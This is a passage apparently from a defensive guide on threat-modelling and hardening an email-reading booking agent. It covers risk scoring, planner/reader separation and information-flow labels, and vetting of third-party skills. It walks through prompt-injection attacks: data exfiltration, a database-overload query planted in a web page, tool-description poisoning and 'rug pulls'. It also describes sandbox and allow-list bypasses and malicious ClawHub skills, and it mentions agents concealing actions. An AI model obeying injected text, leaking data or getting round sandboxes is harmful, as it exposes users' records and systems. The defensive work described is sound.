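The maximum applies across routes because a sensible attacker takes the easiest one. If three routes lead out of the system, blocking the two harder ones does not help. An attacker must achieve every objective, however, so the hardest objective limits the scenario and the score uses the minimum. For example, an attacker who can nearly always inject instructions but can rarely get data out will rarely steal any data.

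In the last stage, MATRA converts the ratings low, moderate and high to 1, 2 and 3, then multiplies likelihood by impact to get the risk score. The possible scores are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9. MATRA rates 9 as very high, 6 as high, and both 3 and 4 as moderate.

### The booking assistant's scores

Van hamme and colleagues score three harms to the database, each before and after some controls:

| Harm | Configuration | First objective | Second objective | Likelihood × impact | Risk |
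|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of customer records | Default | Manipulate model: high | Get data out: high | 3 × 3 | 9 |
| | Network-isolated container | High | High | 3 × 3 | 9 |
| | Email allow-list and output sanitising | High | Low | 1 × 3 | 3 |
| Database overload by a competitor | Default | Manipulate model: high | Exhaust database: high | 3 × 3 | 9 |
| | Query limits | High | Low | 1 × 3 | 3 |
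| Accidental corruption of bookings | Default | Model error: moderate | Change goes through: high | 2 × 3 | 6 |
| | Read-only database role | Moderate | Low | 1 × 3 | 3 |

Email and Telegram run outside the container, so the maximum for the second objective stays high and the score stays at 9. The score falls to 3 if the assistant can write only to addresses on an allow-list and its replies are sanitised to strip dangerous links and images. The lower score is valid only if no other route remains for sending data out. The browser also runs outside the container, and if it could still send data to any address, the maximum rule would return the score to 9.

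To overload the database, the competitor puts an instruction on a web page that the developer later asks the assistant to research. The instruction calls for a query that pairs every booking with every other, which would produce 400 million rows on a platform with 20,000 bookings. The website and the payment system share the database, so customers could neither book nor pay. Limits on the time, cost and number of queries make this second objective hard to achieve. The container would not help, since the database connection has to stay open.

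In the theft and overload scenarios, the likelihood of injection stays high, and the scores fall only because a manipulated assistant can do less. Putting the same effort into a better injection filter would lower these scores only if the filter brought that likelihood below high.

### Threats that need no attacker

Accidental corruption begins with an ordinary instruction from the developer to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The assistant writes a valid database command but leaves out the condition "unpaid", so the command cancels every booking older than 90 days. Customers receive cancellation notices, the payment system tries to refund completed transactions, and the dashboard shows the wrong revenue.

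STRIDE and ATLAS focus on attackers, so a team relying on them could easily miss this scenario. MATRA treats accidents as a threat source with their own trees, in which unexpected model behaviour replaces manipulation by an attacker. An accident has no attacker whose capability can be rated, so the method uses the inherent chance of the error instead. The likelihood of that objective cannot exceed this chance. Van hamme and colleagues rate the chance as moderate and list no control that reduces it. The assistant runs its tool calls, including mistaken ones, without asking anyone for approval.

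A read-only database role blocks the command, but it also prevents the assistant from moving a customer's booking to Saturday. Van hamme and colleagues suggest another control, in which a person confirms each change before it becomes permanent. The developer therefore has to choose between giving up part of the assistant's job and spending time on approvals, and can't make that choice from the score alone.

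The four threat sources do not clearly cover the last item on the OWASP list, an agent that conceals its actions or pursues its own purpose. This behaviour is neither an outsider's attack nor a simple mistake. A team that takes it seriously could add the model as a fifth source and rate its capability as high, since it already has information about the system and holds the credentials.

### Where the scores can mislead

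Every rating in MATRA is a judgement, and small differences in judgement can change the result a lot. In the corruption scenario, Van hamme and colleagues rate the impact as high to reach the scores of 6 and 3, but their own impact table rates accidental damage to the same database as moderate. With that rating, the scores would be 4 and 2. Either rating is defensible, but the lower one could move the scenario down the developer's list.

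A three-level scale is also coarse. A high-impact scenario can only score 3, 6 or 9, so eight of the assistant's nine scenarios would often tie. A high-impact scenario's score also can't fall below 3, however good the controls, unless the team reduces the harm itself, for example by keeping less data. Nothing in the method shows that a risk scored 9 is three times as large as one scored 3.

The min-max rule introduces errors in both directions. The maximum can understate the danger from several moderate routes. If an attacker has five independent paths and each works 30% of the time, the chance that at least one works is

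1 − 0.7^5 = 83%

MATRA would rate both the individual paths and the whole objective as moderate. Real paths are rarely independent, since wording that works on the model in an email will often work on a web page. If all five succeed or fail together, the chance is only 30%. The assistant accepts text from many places, so the true chance could be well above the single-path estimate.

The minimum can overstate the danger. If an attacker must achieve two independent objectives and each succeeds half the time, both succeed only a quarter of the time, but the minimum is still one half. Here too the objectives may be linked, because an attacker skilled enough to achieve one is more likely to achieve the other.

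The rule works with words such as "moderate", which is useful because teams usually lack reliable percentages before testing. A team can reduce the rule's errors by writing down the reason for each rating, counting the moderate vectors under each objective, and raising the objective's rating by one level if there are several. Success rates from the attack tests can later replace some of the guesses.

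### Do threat models find real flaws?

Microsoft's high ranking of threat modelling came from its own security team. Experiments give a mixed picture, and most of them concern ordinary software.

In *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), an industrial team using STRIDE documented 27 threats, and another team using a variant that concentrates on the most important threats documented 13. The researchers found no incorrect threats in either set, but they could not credit 15 of the first team's threats because these lacked an attack scenario or a weakness. That left 12 sound threats against 13, at similar speeds of about three an hour. One team per method is too few to show which method is better, but the results suggest that a long list may contain many threats too vague to act on. For example, "customer data could leak" is too vague, whereas "a customer's email makes the assistant send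 other customers' records to an outside address" gives the developer something to fix.

Such studies show whether the documented threats are sound, but reveal less about threats the team missed. In a 2026 paper, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which STRIDE was slow and prone to missing threats. MATRA's choice of attack trees has some experimental support. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) describes two experiments in which participants did better with attack trees than with misuse cases, written accounts of how someone might abuse a system.

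*Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. The researchers chose two applications whose makers had deliberately included 70 known flaws in total, and gave two tools only the applications' designs and descriptions. An expert then checked whether each flaw matched a threat that a tool had listed. Microsoft's STRIDE tool covered 39 of the 70 flaws, while ThreMoLIA, the researchers' own tool, which uses OpenAI's GPT-5, covered 65. ThreMoLIA covered all ten flaws in the larger application's AI customer-support feature, and Microsoft's tool missed them all.

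The comparison favours the AI-assisted tool in some ways. Adamov and colleagues didn't count irrelevant threats against either tool, and 58 of the 65 successes came from merging two runs that used extra documentation. Given only the diagram, the AI-assisted tool still covered 46 of the 63 flaws in the larger application, compared with 35 for the STRIDE tool. The applications might also have been in GPT-5's training data, although the researchers renamed them. Even so, the gap on AI flaws is so wide that a team building an agent should not rely on a conventional STRIDE tool alone.

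Other tests of AI have gone less well. Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools*, compared 56 AI-generated threat models of two biometric login systems with the work of novices and experts. The tools were particularly bad at finding the threats that experts found. However, software matched the threats by similar wording, so it may have missed some that the tools described differently. Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, tested eight language models in 52 configurations on sorting mobile-network threats into STRIDE's categories. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently or by enough to be reliable.

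Current models are stronger than those in either study, so AI may now do better than these results suggest. With little effort, a solo developer can use AI to find threats they would otherwise overlook, and running it more than once helps, as the merged runs showed. The developer still has to check each suggestion against the map and look for threats the AI missed.

The case closest to the booking assistant is a small German company's system that reads customers' email and writes market reports. Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, applied three AI-aware methods to it and compared the results with OWASP's older list for language-model applications. Nine of that list's ten categories applied, and no method covered more than four. One method missed prompt injection. None covered supply-chain threats or excessive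 agency, which means giving the system more power than it needs.

The company's developers still found the exercise useful, and one wrote that they would not have caught the risk of data leaking through cloud services on their own. The study covers one system, and its three methods date from 2024, before the OWASP list for agents and MATRA. For the booking assistant, though, excessive agency is the threat behind all three scored harms, so a developer who uses one of these older methods should add it by hand, starting with the shell and the database password.

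## Designing the agent to limit the damage of a hijacking

Since excessive agency lies behind all three scored harms, the design should reduce the assistant's power until a successful injection can do little damage. Pirch and colleagues assume that the model is completely untrusted. An operating system treats its users the same way, because its protections have to hold even when someone tricks a user into running malicious software. Evidence on model-level defences supports this assumption. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, describes a study whose attacks got past most of 12 published defences more than 90% of the time.

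The blast radius is the most damage a compromised or mistaken component can do. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) suggests asking what the worst result is that an agent can produce before someone or something else has to make a decision. In the booking assistant's default set-up, a single email could get every customer record stolen or every booking cancelled, because nobody has to approve anything. Requiring approval for outgoing mail would help, but OpenAI points out that approving a message does not change the fact that the agent has already read sensitive records, or close off the other ways for data to leave.

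### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Two short rules help a team spot a dangerous combination of abilities. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes the three abilities that let an attacker steal data through an agent. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) broadens two of them:

| | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Exposure to untrusted content | A: processes untrustworthy inputs |
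| Access | Private data | B: sensitive systems or private data |
| Effect | Communication with the outside | C: changes state or communicates with the outside |

The trifecta has the same three ingredients as a path on the attack-surface map, and removing any one of them breaks the path. Willison (2026) argues in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that the outward channel is usually the easiest to restrict without making the agent much less useful.

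Meta's Rule of Two says that an agent should have at most two of the rule's three properties within a session. An agent that needs all three should not run autonomously, and a person or some other reliable check has to approve its actions. Meta took the name from a 2019 rule for Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser. That rule, which Willison (2025) quotes from *Chromium Docs*, says that code should combine no more than two of untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

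Willison concedes that the trifecta covers only data theft. It doesn't cover an injected instruction to cancel bookings, because no data leaves. Meta's rule does cover this case, because property C includes changes of state. Willison welcomed this but objected that Meta's diagram labelled the combination of A and C "safe". He argued that an agent that reads hostile text and can change things can do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers every sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter. Meta then replaced "safe" with "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reading of B answers the objection, but it also makes B harder to judge, because a team must first decide which systems matter.

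Memory is a more serious problem because Meta does not say whether changing the agent's own stored notes counts as changing state. Suppose the assistant reads a hostile email in a session without database access and saves a note. A later session that can access the database and send mail then reads that note. Each session seems to have only two properties, but together they complete the attack. A team can avoid this by treating memory as an untrusted input under the rule, as it does on the attack-surface map.

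Meta also says that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes. An agent could satisfy the rule and still accidentally cancel paid bookings, because that mistake needs no untrusted input.

### Applying the rule to the booking assistant

The assistant has all three properties. Meta works through the same problem for an imaginary email agent, and its three solutions suggest three versions of the assistant:

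- Without A, it reads mail only from senders the developer trusts. Customer support becomes impossible, but this could suit a separate session for deploying the developer's own code.
- Without B, it cannot reach the database, old mail or the password file. It could explain the refund policy but not move a booking.
- Without C, it reads mail and looks up bookings, but a person confirms each change and each reply. Meta also accepts replies without confirmation if they go only to trusted recipients.

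The last version is the most useful for support, but choosing trusted recipients is difficult. Van hamme and colleagues recommend an allow-list of addresses. However, the attacker they consider most realistic is a customer, and the assistant has to write to customers. If the list includes every customer, an injected instruction can make the assistant reply to the attacker with other people's records.

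The developer can close most of this gap by starting a new session for each email and giving it access only to the sender's bookings. The assistant then has no more authority over the data than the customer does, which is similar to Hardy's remedy for the compiler. The harness also has to verify the sender, since an attacker can forge the address on an email. Someone who has taken over a customer's mailbox could still reach that customer's bookings, but not the rest of the database.

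### Separating the model that plans from the model that reads

Even in this smaller session, the customer's text can influence which tool the model calls next. Several designs remove that influence by using one model to plan and another to read. Van hamme and colleagues include this separation among the layered controls they recommend. For the booking assistant it could work like this:

1. The planner receives the developer's instruction and the list of tools, but never the email.
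2. It writes a plan with a branch for each kind of request it expects. The branch for a change of date checks availability, moves the booking and sends a standard confirmation.
3. The reader, a second model without tools, receives the email. It returns the kind of request, chosen from a fixed list, along with a booking number and a date.
4. Ordinary code checks that the booking belongs to the sender and that the date is valid.
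5. The harness carries out the matching branch with those values.

An injected instruction to email the customer list now reaches only the reader, which cannot email anyone. The attacker can still make the reader return a wrong value, such as a different date for the attacker's own booking. The main drawback is that the agent is less flexible. If a customer asks to split a booking across two weekends and the plan has no branch for that, the harness has to pass the email to the developer.

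A 2025 paper, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes this separation and five other patterns:

- Action selector: the model picks from a fixed menu of actions and never sees their results. It suits simple requests, but the model cannot adjust to what it finds.
- Plan then execute: the model fixes its sequence of tool calls before reading anything untrusted. Injected text can't add a call, but it can still change what a reply says.
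- Map-reduce: a separate model handles each document and returns a restricted result, so one hostile email cannot affect the handling of the others.
- Code then execute: the planner writes a program that calls the tools and sends untrusted text to a reader without tools.
- Context minimisation: the harness deletes text from the prompt once it has served its purpose. Later steps cannot obey the deleted text, but they can't consult it either.

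CaMeL, a design from the 2025 paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, extends the program-writing pattern. The planner turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. A special interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its source and who may see it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against written policies. For example, it might allow a date taken from an email to go into the booking system but block mail to an address taken from the same email.

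This record-keeping is a form of information-flow control, an older technique that Costa and colleagues applied to agents in 2025. Each value carries two labels, one for how far the system trusts it and one for who may read it. When the agent combines values *x* and *y* into a new value *z*, the labels combine too:

trust(*z*) = min(trust(*x*), trust(*y*))

readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

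When two pieces of data are combined, the result is only as trustworthy as the less trusted piece, and only people allowed to read both may read it. For example, if Ana and the developer may read Ana's booking, and Ben and the developer may read Ben's, then only the developer may read a message that draws on both. The harness therefore blocks the agent from sending that message to Ana or Ben, even if an attacker has hijacked the model.

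The labels can also block legitimate work. Once a customer's email enters the prompt, everything the model writes afterwards is labelled low-trust, including the correct request to move the booking. The usual remedy is for the harness to let through a value with a restricted format after checking it. The harness can accept a valid date from the reader because a date can't contain an instruction, but it can't safely accept a paragraph of free text.

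These designs protect better than a filter because code outside the model enforces the limits. But the protection depends on correct labels and policies, and it does not make the content true, so a customer could still get a false statement into a summary that the developer reads. A team should run any such design on real past requests and record how many it completes, as well as how many attacks it stops.

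Adopting one of these designs may also mean building a new agent. Willison notes that the design-pattern and CaMeL papers help people who develop applications, but not users who connect ready-made tools. Because OpenClaw puts everything into one shared prompt, the booking developer would probably do better to write a small, dedicated support agent than to try to add the separation to OpenClaw.

### Identity, credentials and permissions

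Other controls are standard practice for ordinary software. The assistant currently uses the developer's mail account and a database password with full write access. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity, with its own keys, and refusing access to any agent or key missing from a trusted register. With a separate identity for the assistant, the developer can tell from the logs whether they or the assistant made a change, and can revoke the assistant's access without locking anyone else out.

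Short-lived credentials limit the damage if one is stolen. In OpenAI's scheme, each task starts with a token tied to the agent, the person who requested the work and the permitted purpose. The harness exchanges this token for a credential that works on only one resource and soon expires. OpenAI also recommends keeping credentials out of the model's context window, so that injected text cannot make the model reveal them. The developer needs a way both to stop an agent and to cancel its credentials, because stopping the agent may leave its credentials valid, and cancelling them does not stop work already under way.

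The system should check permissions at every call. The agencies describe a support agent that checks permissions at start-up and then relies on the stored results. When an attacker compromises its scheduling component, the agent can still call account-management functions that should have required a new check. OpenAI advises placing each check as close as possible to the thing it protects, such as enforcing a spending limit in the payment system.

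A permission check can miss an action that is allowed in general but wrong for the task. In OpenAI's example, an agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and pays to renew it. The supplier and the amount are within its limits, but nobody asked it to enter a new contract. Permissions therefore have to describe the task as well as the system.

For the booking assistant, the most useful change is to remove the shell and the database password from support work. One function could replace them. It would take a booking number and a new date, check that the booking belongs to the sender, and change only that booking. The model could no longer read the whole customer table or write the faulty command that cancels every old booking. The developer would have to write a similar function for each further task, but could start with the most common requests.

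Developers can also make some actions reversible. A cancellation could wait an hour before the platform notifies the customer and issues a refund, which gives the developer time to spot a mistake. An email can't be recalled once it is sent, so any delay has to come before sending.

### Sandboxes and outbound allow-lists

A sandbox works only if every route to the protected files and networks passes through it. In November 2025, the file tool in Google's coding tool Antigravity blocked access to a protected file of credentials, but the model read the file through the shell. Willison recommends giving coding agents only credentials for test accounts with strict spending limits, so that stolen credentials can do little damage. Similarly, an agent doing web research can use a browser with no logged-in accounts.

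Outbound allow-lists restrict the addresses to which an agent can connect. Willison's notes describe several that failed:

- Antigravity's default list included a site that records incoming requests for anyone who sets up a page there.
- Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general-purpose agent, could connect to Anthropic's own service. An attacker could supply a key to their own account there and have the agent upload the user's files to it.
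- Salesforce's Agentforce trusted a domain whose registration had expired, and researchers bought it.
- Claude's web-fetching tool could not open an address that the model had composed, but it could follow links on pages it had already opened. A researcher built a site where the model spelled out private details by choosing one link after another.

The first three lists included a destination but did not specify who could receive data there. An allow-list should therefore specify the account as well as the domain where possible, and someone should review it regularly. Messages to a trusted recipient may still leak data. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval, and images in those emails could send data to an attacker when the user opened the message. The booking assistant should therefore send plain text with no images and only fixed links.

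A stricter approach is to switch off most outward channels. In June 2026, OpenAI released Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which limits outgoing network requests through fixed rules instead of a model's judgement. It doesn't prevent injection, and a hostile web page can still make an answer wrong. OpenAI's security chief said the mode was not meant for everyone, because it removes some functions.

### Four agents tested as operating systems

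Pirch and colleagues tested how well four existing agents apply these controls. They compared an agent to an operating system, with the model as the untrusted user, the harness as the kernel that enforces the rules, and tools as the system calls through which a program requests a service. They tested OpenClaw and three similar agents: IronClaw, a rewrite that puts security first; Nanobot, which keeps its code small; and NemoClaw, Nvidia's wrapper that runs OpenClaw inside a container.

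The researchers tried 16 attacks on each agent, either by sending it messages or by installing a malicious skill. Each agent ran in its own virtual machine, which they reset before every test. They monitored files and network traffic from outside the agent, so they did not have to rely on its account of events. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

| Successful attacks on | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
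|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool interface (2) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Isolation between users and skills (5) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Sandbox (5) | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Outgoing communication (2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Logs and audits (2) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total (16) | 16 | 7 | 7 | 11 |

Sandboxing made the clearest difference. OpenClaw, with its sandbox off by default, failed all five of those tests, while the other three agents had two failures in total. But NemoClaw's container didn't separate the users or skills inside it, and NemoClaw failed every isolation test. All four agents let one user steal another's data and sent messages to outsiders without authorisation. A developer serving several customers from one agent therefore can't assume that the customers' sessions are separate.

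The totals are a rough guide. Four of the attacks did not apply to IronClaw, partly because it has fewer features, and a leaked system prompt counts the same as a rewritten program file. The researchers mostly used recommended default settings, so an expert could configure the agents more safely. The main tests used an open-weight model, Qwen 3.5. When the researchers repeated the tests on IronClaw with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5, most of the attacks still worked, though some needed rewording. A better model is therefore unlikely to make up for missing controls in the harness.

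### How far human approval can be trusted

Meta's rule falls back on human approval when an agent needs all three properties, which helps only if people read what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone does not prove that users are careless.

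Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose, so developers may be more careful with their own systems. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful.

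The experiment supported Anthropic's decision to make auto mode the default. In this mode, a classifier reviews each action in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Human testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring routine human approval as well would have raised the total only to 943, or 89.6%.

Automated review has its own limits. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode, and no attack succeeded. If the ten runs of a scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the true success rate on similar attacks could still be as high as about 4%. Willison doubts that any classifier could catch a malicious software package whose installation looks like a normal step in the job. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

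People seem to pay more attention when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections may be about quality rather than safety, but they suggest that people read plans before answering.

The agencies recommend human approval for actions where a mistake would cause serious harm, such as deleting critical records or sending data out of the network. The designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. OpenAI adds that the reviewer should see the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. The booking developer would learn very little from a prompt to approve "a database command", but would see the mistake if the prompt showed how many bookings the command would cancel and how many of those customers had already paid.

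The assistant could therefore move a single booking for a verified customer without approval. It would need the developer's approval for refunds, messages to new addresses, and any change to more than one booking, so approval requests would be rare enough for the developer to read them.

### Controls for the booking assistant

| Threat | Control | Cost to usefulness | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
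| An email makes the assistant disclose other customers' records | A new session per email, with access only to the verified sender's bookings | It cannot answer questions that involve several customers | An attacker who controls a customer's mailbox |
| Injected text chooses the next action | Separate planner and reader, with checks in ordinary code | Unusual requests go to the developer | False values in permitted fields, and wrong policies |
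| Data leaves through links, images or web requests | Plain-text replies and a reviewed outbound allow-list | Less web research, no attachments or custom links | Approved services that pass data on |
| Injected text persists in memory | No permanent notes from sessions that read email | It forgets customers' preferences | Customer text stored in the database |
| A faulty command changes many bookings | A function that changes one booking, with approval for bulk changes | Bulk jobs take longer | Repeated small errors, and approval without reading |
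| An attacker steals a credential | A separate identity and short-lived credentials kept out of the prompt | More set-up work | Misuse before the credential expires |
| A malicious command damages the workstation | No shell for support work, and a sandbox around the whole agent | Coding needs a separate agent | Flaws in the sandbox and the connections it allows |

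## Vetting third-party tools, skills and models

The booking assistant reads and sends email through a community plugin. Even if the developer tightly limits the model, the plugin still has access to the mail account, and its author can change the plugin. The developer therefore has to check the plugin and every other third-party component.

An ordinary software library does nothing until a program runs its code, but a third-party tool can steer an agent without ever running. The harness puts the description of every connected tool into the prompt, where the model reads it, and that description may be hostile. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) explains that a skill consists mainly of written instructions and may contain little or no code, yet it can direct an agent to run commands, open files and use the network. A reviewer who checks only a skill's program files would therefore miss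 the instructions, which are its most important part.

### How add-ons go wrong

Tool poisoning means hiding instructions for the model in a tool's description. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) demonstrated it on Cursor, a coding agent, with a tool that added two numbers. Its description also included instructions to read files containing passwords and login keys, and to pass their contents along with the numbers. Cursor followed them. It asked the user to approve the call, but the approval window did not show the keys.

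In a second experiment, the researchers connected Cursor to a trusted server with an email tool and a malicious server with another tool for adding numbers. The adding tool's description claimed that all email had to go to a certain address for technical reasons. When the user asked to email someone else, the model used the trusted tool but sent the message to the attacker. The adding tool never ran, so a log of tool calls would have listed only the trusted tool. A calendar tool's description could redirect the booking assistant's replies in the same way. Invariant Labs gave no success rates. Newer models may ignore such crude instructions, but they still read tool descriptions.

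Approving a description once is not enough, because an MCP server can change it later. Invariant Labs calls this a "rug pull".

Attackers also use lookalike names. On ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw skills, the security firm Koi (2026) found 29 malicious skills whose names resembled that of the marketplace's command-line tool. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes one that ClawHub removed on 3 February 2026. A near-identical copy was still live and had almost 100 installations.

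An update can make a genuine add-on malicious. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that 487 public code repositories carried one attacker's malware in late November. Twenty belonged to real developers, and the attacker had altered these with a stolen access token. Anyone who updated from one of the twenty would have got malware from a source they had good reason to trust.

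Some add-ons load code or instructions from elsewhere while they run. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report*, found this in 2.9% of ClawHub skills and 21% of the skills they had confirmed as malicious. In June 2026 the security firm AIR demonstrated the risk with a harmless test skill. According to The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, every scanner AIR tried marked the skill as safe, and AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents. AIR then changed the content behind a link in the skill, which the scanners could not have foreseen (Hoppe, 2026, *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*). Hoppe also notes that AIR sells security products and that some of its account is self-reported.

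### Malicious skills in ClawHub

In January 2026, anyone with a week-old account on the code-sharing site GitHub could publish skills on ClawHub. Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc* (2026) dates the first malicious skill to 27 January. Four days later, seven accounts uploaded 386 more. Most of the malicious skills looked professional but listed a "prerequisite" to install first, which was malware that stole passwords and cryptocurrency.

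Koi audited the whole marketplace and reported 341 malicious skills on 1 February. It attributed 335 of them to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. Within days, Antiy CERT published its own count, as did Beurer-Kellner and colleagues at Snyk. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, later examined a much larger marketplace.

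| Source | Date in 2026 | What they examined | What they flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 1 February | All 2,857 skills then listed | 341 malicious |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3 February | 3,984 skills ever listed | 76 confirmed malicious by hand; 534 with a critical issue, by automated scan |
| Antiy CERT | 5 February | ClawHub's historical repository | At least 1,184 malicious packages |
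| Koi | 16 February | More than 10,700 skills | 824 malicious |
| Koc and colleagues | 31 May | Latest public versions of 67,453 skills | 206 malicious and 25,504 suspicious, by automated verdict |

The counts differ partly because the researchers counted different things. Antiy CERT included packages that ClawHub had already removed, while Koc and colleagues looked only at what was still public. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues counted each skill once, however many versions it had. They also ran out of time to check everything their scanner flagged, so their count of 76 is a minimum. The malicious share fell from 12% in Koi's first audit to 0.3% in May. Removals, new screening and the marketplace's growth all lowered it, so the drop does not show that attackers lost interest.

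Some published figures are mislabelled or unsourced. *SoK: Agentic Skills* (Jiang et al., 2026) gives ClawHub a "malicious-skill rate" of 36.8%, but in Snyk's report the same figure includes skills with lesser issues, such as careless handling of passwords, and many of those skills are legitimate. Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) states that the campaign led to 247,000 installations and the theft of $2.3 million in cryptocurrency, but names no source for either number.

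ClawHub responded by removing skills, hiding any that three users reported, and adding automated scans. Unit 42 (2026), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five harmful skills available between February and May. One hid its malicious command in a file with 22 megabytes of padding, because many scanners skip very large files. Another contained no malware for an antivirus program to find. It gave financial advice and fetched a list of products before each answer, so its publisher could change the recommendations at any time and earn commission on them.

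A skill's popularity is poor evidence that it is safe. Tencent describes a March test in which the security firm Silverfort found that anyone could inflate ClawHub's download counts, and did so to push its own test skill to the top of the rankings. Agents that chose skills for themselves also favoured the most downloaded ones. Reviews help little either, since Xiong and Zhang found that 78% of skills had no stars or comments.

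### How well scanners detect bad skills

Xiong and Zhang compared ClawHub's three scanners with human judgement. Two reviewers, who could not see the scanners' results, examined 180 skills sampled from a pool of 276 and decided which needed human review, a broader category than malicious skills. The language-model scanner caught 61% of the skills that needed review. VirusTotal, which combines the results of about 70 antivirus engines, caught 25%, and static analysis, which searches for risky patterns in code and text, caught 22%.

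Running all three scanners catches only slightly more than running the language-model scanner alone. The published rates imply that about 107 of the 276 skills needed review. The language-model scanner would find about 65 of them, and all three together would find about 70, with about 20 more false alarms. About 37 would get no flag from any of the three. The pool included only skills whose files the researchers could match exactly to an archive from March, so the rates may not hold for the whole marketplace.

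Scanners give different results partly because they check for different things. In the data from Koc and colleagues, VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawHub judged malicious. SkillSpector, NVIDIA's scanner for risky instructions and permissions, flagged only 14 of them, but 75% of the skills that ClawHub judged merely suspicious. ClawHub's verdicts drew on these same scanners, so the figures show what each one flags rather than how accurate it is. *Context Matters* (2026) also found little overlap when it ran five scanners on 27,111 skills from another marketplace, skills.sh: 72% of the flagged skills were flagged by only one scanner.

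Beurer-Kellner and colleagues report much better results for their own scanner, whose critical-level detectors caught 90% to 100% of the confirmed malicious skills and raised no false alarms on 100 popular ones. But they had found those malicious skills by checking what the scanner flagged, so the test could not measure how many the scanner misses. A team can reasonably reject a skill that a scanner flags as malware, but a clean scan is not enough reason to approve one.

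### A vetting procedure

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies recommend most of the following steps, and the researchers above supply the rest.

1. Make an inventory. A software bill of materials lists every component, its version, its supplier and the components it depends on. For an agent, it should include the model, skills, MCP servers and tool descriptions.
2. Keep a registry of approved tools and versions. The harness should refuse anything else, including skills that the agent tries to install for itself.
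3. Pin each version. The team records a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the files and the description, and the harness refuses to load the tool if the hash changes. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) also advises blocking scripts that untrusted packages run during installation.
4. Check the publisher's signature, if there is one.
5. Read the code and the description together. The reviewer looks for instructions unrelated to the tool's purpose, permissions it doesn't need and outside addresses it contacts. The agencies also recommend rewriting descriptions in a plain standard format, because models choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often.
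6. Try the tool in isolation, with invented data and no real credentials. Unit 42 recommends comparing every outgoing connection with the tool's documentation.
7. Repeat the approval whenever the code, description, permissions or publisher changes.

When researchers expose a malicious part, the team can use the inventory to check whether its agent contains that part, but the inventory doesn't detect malicious parts itself. Pinning stops silent changes to the files and descriptions the team has recorded. It doesn't stop changes to content that a skill fetches while it runs, or to code on someone else's server. The developer can reject add-ons that rely on either, or keep a local copy with the outside links removed. Pinning also holds back security fixes, so someone has to look for updates and approve them.

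A signature proves that a file came from the holder of a particular key and has not changed since it was signed, but not that the publisher is honest or that the rest of the package is safe. ThreatRoundup describes a campaign that used a genuine, validly signed updater for the text editor Notepad++, which loaded a malicious file that the attacker had put in the same folder. Koc and colleagues proposed signing for ClawHub, which had not yet introduced it when they wrote.

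A trial tests what a tool does rather than relying on its description. Koc and colleagues consider this the most accurate way to assess risk, but too resource-intensive to apply easily to a whole marketplace. A trial can still miss a tool that behaves well until a later date or until its publisher changes a linked page, so the team should keep monitoring outgoing connections after release.

### What a small team can do in an afternoon

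The booking developer has few components to vet, so a basic version of most of these steps takes only an afternoon. The quickest improvement is to uninstall everything the assistant doesn't need. The developer can then list what remains, turn off automatic updates, record versions and hashes, and read the email plugin's instructions in full. For a quick check, Tencent suggests looking at whether the permissions match the stated function, whether the text contains unfamiliar web addresses, and whether the author has published more than 200 skills. A test mailbox with a few invented customers is enough for a first trial.

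Several projects offer skills that scan other skills, including Koi's Clawdex. These scanners can save time, but Koi found fake security scanners among the malicious skills, so a scanner needs the same vetting as any other add-on.

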